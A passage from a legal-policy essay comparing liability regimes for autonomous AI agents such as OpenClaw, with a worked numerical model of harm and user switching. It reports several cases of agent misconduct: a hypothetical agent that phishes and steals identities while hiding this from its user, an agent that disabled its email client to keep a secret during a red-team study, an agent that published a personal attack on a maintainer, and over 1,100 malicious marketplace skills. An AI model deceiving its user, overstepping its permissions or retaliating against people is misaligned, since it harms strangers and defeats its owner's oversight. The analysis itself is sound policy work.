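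Cost could also explain the difference. An automated reviewer runs an AI model on many of the agent's actions, which costs money. Anthropic owns the model and stopped charging its subscribers for these reviews in August. OpenClaw is free, but its users generally pay a model provider or run a model on their own machines, so turning the reviewer on by default would make the agent slower and often more expensive to run.

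## What each regime would do to the harm agents cause

A liability rule can make companies' agents safer and still increase total harm, if it drives enough people to agents whose makers pay for none of the harm they cause. To predict total harm, we need to know how cautious each agent would become and who would keep using it.

### Strict liability for every maker

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants AI developers to pay for the harm their systems do to outsiders, however careful the developers were. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he uses the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian to make Shavell's point about driving. A court will not ask whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI just as narrowly and ask whether a company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have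 released the system at all.

He also imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. Under a negligence rule, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have stopped the theft, and there may not be one. Weil argues that the model's developer should pay if everyone else in the chain is innocent. In 2014, David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, similarly proposed strict liability for driverless car crashes that nobody can explain.

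Weil helped design Rhode Island's 2025 liability bill, and the Rhode Island Legislature's *H 8052* (2026) takes the same approach. It would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. The bill applies only if neither the user nor any intermediary that "fine-tuned, scaffolded, or otherwise modified" the system intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. According to BillTrack50 (2026), a developer could avoid liability by proving that the AI met the standard of care expected of a human. A committee held the bill for further study in March 2026.

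OpenClaw is scaffolding around somebody else's model. If running commands without approval is negligent, the model's developer owes nothing under the bill, and the victim has to sue the project. If it isn't negligent, the developer pays for harm caused by a default it did not choose. The developer would then have a reason to refuse its model to agents that never ask for approval, which would put pressure on open-source projects even if nobody sued them. But users could switch to a model that runs on their own machines.

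Others would make open-source developers pay directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, calls for strict liability for general-purpose AI and wants the rules to cover open-source systems, even non-commercial ones (Fernandez, 2023, *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*).

Companies would respond to such a rule by limiting agents' autonomy and buying safeguards. The OpenClaw Foundation has staff and donors to lose, so it would probably do the same or shut down. An anonymous volunteer with no savings would change nothing, and OpenClaw's licence lets anyone republish the existing code. The rule could therefore replace a maintained project with unmaintained copies.

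Insolvency weakens strict liability for large companies too. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion choosing between a release with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either accident would bankrupt the developer, so only a negligence rule gives it a reason to choose the safer release.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes charging companies for near misses. In one example, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk was $2 billion. A court could divide that amount among the 100 victims, adding $20 million in punitive damages to each award. Weil accepts that current doctrine generally requires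 malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that the chance of a catastrophe is very hard to estimate.

In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he also says he would be nervous about strict liability for open-source releases when people misuse the model, the public gains much of the benefit, and nobody can reduce the risk without losing that benefit. He has no such hesitation when a system does harm of its own accord. An agent that deletes the wrong files is closer to this case, so his doubts would not justify exempting OpenClaw from strict liability.

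### Strict liability with an open-source exemption

Product liability already comes close to this. According to Ramakrishnan, the law professor Catherine Sharkey is probably the most prominent defender of applying it to AI. She argues that claimants could use a developer's choices about training data and testing to support a product claim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida accepted that a chatbot can be a product.

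American product liability arguably covers a company that gives code away to promote its paid services, but almost certainly doesn't cover a volunteer. Ramakrishnan gives a good reason not to extend it to volunteers. Product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who put a defective free model into a free app could owe damages for a flaw in somebody else's work.

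*Untangling AI Openness*, by Parth Nobel, Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma (2026), argues that volunteers lack the money to survive a lawsuit, so a blunt liability rule could leave the market to large companies. But it also describes a perverse result of present law, which may attach the least legal risk to the kind of openness that is hardest to reverse. Developers who release powerful components and give up all control over them can argue that they did not cause the harm and could not have prevented it, while those who publish their logs and safety evaluations give claimants evidence.

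Lawmakers could instead make only the developers of large models liable. According to BillTrack50 (2025), a New York bill would impose strict liability for injuries to non-users, but only on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would cover the developers of many models that people use with OpenClaw, whether or not they published those models, but not the volunteers.

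### How many users would have to switch

An exemption leaves people free to move from a restricted agent to an unrestricted one. In the earlier worked example, an agent causes third parties 10.2 thousand dollars of harm a year if its maker is strictly liable, 20 under negligence and 40 if a disclaimer protects the maker against everyone. Treat these as figures per user, and suppose that strict liability for companies leads a share *s* of users to choose disclaimed open-source agents. Average harm is then

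10.2(1 − s) + 40s = 10.2 + 29.8s.

This passes 20 when *s* is about 0.33, so strict liability for companies leads to more harm than negligence would if more than about a third of users switch. Counting the agents' benefits as well lowers the threshold slightly, to 0.28.

The calculation assumes that people who switch give the new agent the same tasks and access, and that its makers never pay damages. It also assumes that nobody would use an open-source agent under a negligence rule, but if some people did, the threshold would still be a third of the companies' remaining customers.

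The assumption about courts matters more. Negligence leads to harm of 20 only if courts ignore how much an agent does without approval. If they count autonomy as part of reasonable care, companies' agents cause harm of 10.2 under either rule, and any extra switching that strict liability causes adds to the total.

Safeguards in open-source agents change the result too. If a share *q* of their users have a safeguard that halves the harm, these agents cause 40 − 20q on average, and the threshold becomes

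s = 9.8 / (29.8 − 20q).

If half the users were protected, about half of all users would have to switch before strict liability did worse than negligence, and if all users were protected, all of them would have to switch.

The figure of 40 may also be too high, because an agent that is free to act alone does not always do so. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. Even with unrestricted access to the command line, the agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. They still did damage. One had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client to protect a secret. If unrestricted agents cause harm of 30 instead of 40, the threshold again rises to about half.

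### Negligence for companies and volunteers

Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026) that volunteers should be held to the ordinary standard of care. In Choi's view, immunity for open-source developers rests on the discredited idea that charities should not have to pay for the harm they do, and generosity doesn't remove the reasons for requiring due care.

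*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) uses the law on donated food and blood as a model. It explains that the common law gave donors no special protection, and that legislatures later created limited safe harbours for them. Lawmakers could do the same for code, perhaps by protecting volunteers who fix known flaws and leave safeguards switched on.

Such a rule would affect safeguards more than approval prompts. In the worked example, leaving out the safeguard is negligent. Volunteers could include it at little cost to themselves, since their users would pay to run it, and even volunteers with modest savings would have a reason to do so. If they did, open-source agents would cause harm of 20. With strict liability for companies as well, average harm would be 10.2 + 9.8s, which is below 20 unless everyone switches to open-source agents.

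Volunteers can already face negligence claims in America and Europe, but those claims are hard to win. Ramakrishnan points out that a company hosting a model can record how people use it, whereas the victim of an attack that used a published model may be unable to show which model it was. This gives developers a reason to publish their models instead of hosting them, even though publishing is riskier. Under negligence, they at least have to weigh the advantage of being harder to trace against the chance that a jury will find the release careless.

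Weil's SUV example is the main objection to negligence, because it suggests courts will never ask whether an agent should have been so autonomous. Ramakrishnan replies that courts do sometimes find a whole activity too dangerous. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket at a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use.

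These cases help most with very dangerous systems. Courts may well leave alone the autonomy of an inbox agent that occasionally deletes the wrong message, just as they generally don't ask whether a car trip was necessary.

Ramakrishnan would also let a negligence claim reach the jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort. Under the proposal, courts would compensate some purely financial and emotional losses when the model's behaviour resembled serious human wrongdoing. The victims of Weil's phishing agent could then recover stolen money without identifying a precaution that should have been taken, but a client who lost a contract because an agent misfiled an email probably could not recover the loss.

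### Disclaimers for everyone

Supporters of weaker liability think courts are moving too early. Weil's 2025 article answers Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules. Frazier argued that norms for AI are still forming, that judges lack technical expertise, and that differing state rules would hurt small developers most. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* is sceptical of attempts to extend liability to software, and says some of their backers are trial lawyers who want a bigger market.

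In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu (2026) supports fault-based liability in general but would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI. Wu accepts that openness may increase misuse but thinks the exemption is worth it to encourage open-source development.

If disclaimers held against everyone, harm in the worked example would be 40 whichever agent people chose. Real companies would probably cause less harm, because they also worry about customers, regulators and their reputations, but strangers would depend on those worries for protection.

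Weil argues that uncertainty about risk is a reason to favor liability. Regulators have to decide in advance how large a risk is, while under liability companies pay only when somebody is hurt. People who disagree about how dangerous agents are can therefore still agree on who should pay. This argument is weaker for open-source developers, since one large claim could end a project that does more good than harm.

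### Price and trouble

The worked example may also suggest why people would switch to open-source agents. Suppose that competition makes companies sell their agents at cost, that open-source agents are free, and that users ignore harm to strangers. A strictly liable company's agent is worth $45,900 a year to its user. Its price is $15,200, which covers the safeguard and the expected damages, so the user keeps $30,700. An unrestricted free agent is worth $50,000, minus the trouble of setting it up and maintaining it.

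Before counting that trouble, the user therefore gains 19.3 by switching, of which 15.2 comes from the lower price and only 4.1 from the extra autonomy. Under a negligence rule that ignores autonomy, the gain is 5, the price of the safeguard. A strictly liable company could lose customers mainly because its agent is expensive, even if few of them mind the prompts.

The next table assumes that the trouble of using an open-source agent varies evenly among users, from nothing to 50.

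| Rule | Share using open-source agents | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for everyone, and open-source projects close | 0% | 10.2 |
| Strict liability for companies, effective negligence for volunteers | 29% | 13.0 |
| Negligence for companies that counts autonomy, nothing for volunteers | 18% | 15.6 |
| Strict liability for companies, nothing for volunteers | 39% | 21.7 |
| Negligence for companies that ignores autonomy, nothing for volunteers | 10% | 22.0 |
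| Disclaimers for everyone | 0% | 40.0 |

The near tie between strict liability and the narrower kind of negligence depends on the range of trouble involved in using open-source agents. If it runs only up to 25, harm is 33.2 under strict liability for companies and 24 under negligence. If it runs up to 100, the figures are 16 and 21. The case for putting strict liability on companies alone weakens as open-source agents become easier to use.

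Setting up an OpenClaw agent took considerable trouble in early 2026. Shapira and colleagues call it "a messy, failure-prone process". They had to install some software by hand, and email accounts needed a lot of human help. When talking to an agent didn't fix a problem, they used coding agents such as Claude Code. Most people who want their inbox sorted would have given up. But Trend Micro found OpenClaw surprisingly easy to use, and installing it takes less work than connecting it to all of a user's services.

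Model quality is less of a barrier. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate that open models trail closed ones by about three months on average. OpenClaw's users can also connect it to a leading company's model.

Lower prices helped attract people to kit aircraft and home-built insulin systems, but the insulin systems still had only about 1,500 users in 2019. Even a free and effective alternative can attract very few people if it is hard to assemble.

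Claude Code's users avoided approval prompts by simply turning them off. As long as companies allow this, people who want a more autonomous agent don't have to switch to another one. A company that had to pay for every accident might remove the option, which could drive away more users than a cautious default would. None of this evidence measures how people respond to a change in liability, so the true share could be well above or below a third.

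### Making sellers, deployers and users pay

Lawmakers can exempt the people who write an open-source agent without exempting those who sell it or use it in business. In the worked example, a business that is liable for all its agent's harm gains nothing by switching from a company's agent to a free one. If it runs the free agent itself, it will limit autonomy, add the safeguard and pay for the remaining harm, which leaves it with 30.7, the same as with a company's agent. If such businesses make up half of those who would otherwise switch, the threshold rises from a third to two-thirds.

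This also puts responsibility on someone who can prevent the harm. *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), by an open-source developer, notes that whoever builds a product decides which data and tools the system can reach, which actions need human approval and what the system logs. A business that sets up OpenClaw for its staff makes most of those decisions itself.

Nobel and colleagues suggest a milder version, a "duty to inquire" that grows with the risk. A business would have to read the published warnings and vulnerability reports before relying on an open component. They warn that too heavy a duty would discourage adoption. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state bills would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

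Private users are harder to reach, though they too can hurt strangers. *Acting with AI* recounts that in February 2026 a software maintainer rejected a code contribution from an agent in an OpenClaw-style set-up. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had reportedly given it wide freedom to find bugs, answer other programmers and blog, and had not reviewed the post. Requiring approval before publication would have given the operator a chance to stop the post.

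The law review article *Just Strict Liability* argues that people who hand certain tasks to machines should compensate anyone harmed as a result, even if the decision was reasonable, because a machine cannot give others the attention a human would. But few individuals could pay a large award. In the worked example, users whose assets cover a quarter of the loss would skip the safeguard and cause harm of 27.8. That is still less than 40, and the rule raises the switching threshold to 0.56, if users know about it and expect victims to find them.

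### Marketplaces, insurance and stewards

OpenClaw users can add abilities to their agents by downloading "skills" from a marketplace called ClawHub. Tews and Kolpakov (2026) report in *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum* that attackers uploaded more than 1,100 malicious skills within 60 days of its launch. Convincing instructions led users to paste commands that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Tews and Kolpakov want marketplaces to report malicious packages, submit to audits, and be liable if they fail to act.

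Making hosts liable would put the duty on someone who can check a skill once for everybody. It would do nothing about an agent that deletes the wrong email by mistake. Nobel and colleagues also worry that it would discourage hosts from providing an essential service. If ClawHub closed, its users might get their skills from websites that check nothing, which would be another kind of switching.

Compulsory insurance covers harm that developers cannot pay for themselves. Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not release the model. The developer would therefore have to satisfy an insurer before an accident happens, which helps if the developer is overconfident.

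Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, object to the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they create. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If the maker's disclaimer is enforceable against everyone, its policy costs almost nothing and gives it no reason to change its agent.

Compulsory insurance would suit companies that sell or deploy open-source agents, but requiring volunteers to buy it before publishing code would often amount to a ban. It would also be hard to enforce against private users, because nobody can see which agents are running on people's laptops, whereas the police can check whether a car is insured from its number plate.

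Light duties on stewards could have a disproportionately large effect, because safeguards in open-source agents raise the switching threshold so much. Lawmakers could add a duty to ship agents with a safeguard switched on. OpenClaw already has an automated reviewer, so the foundation would have little to build, though some users would turn the reviewer off.

In the United States, such a duty might also face a First Amendment challenge. Nobel and colleagues note that courts may treat source code as protected speech, which could limit rules about publishing it. Rules for businesses that sell or run an agent would be less open to that challenge.
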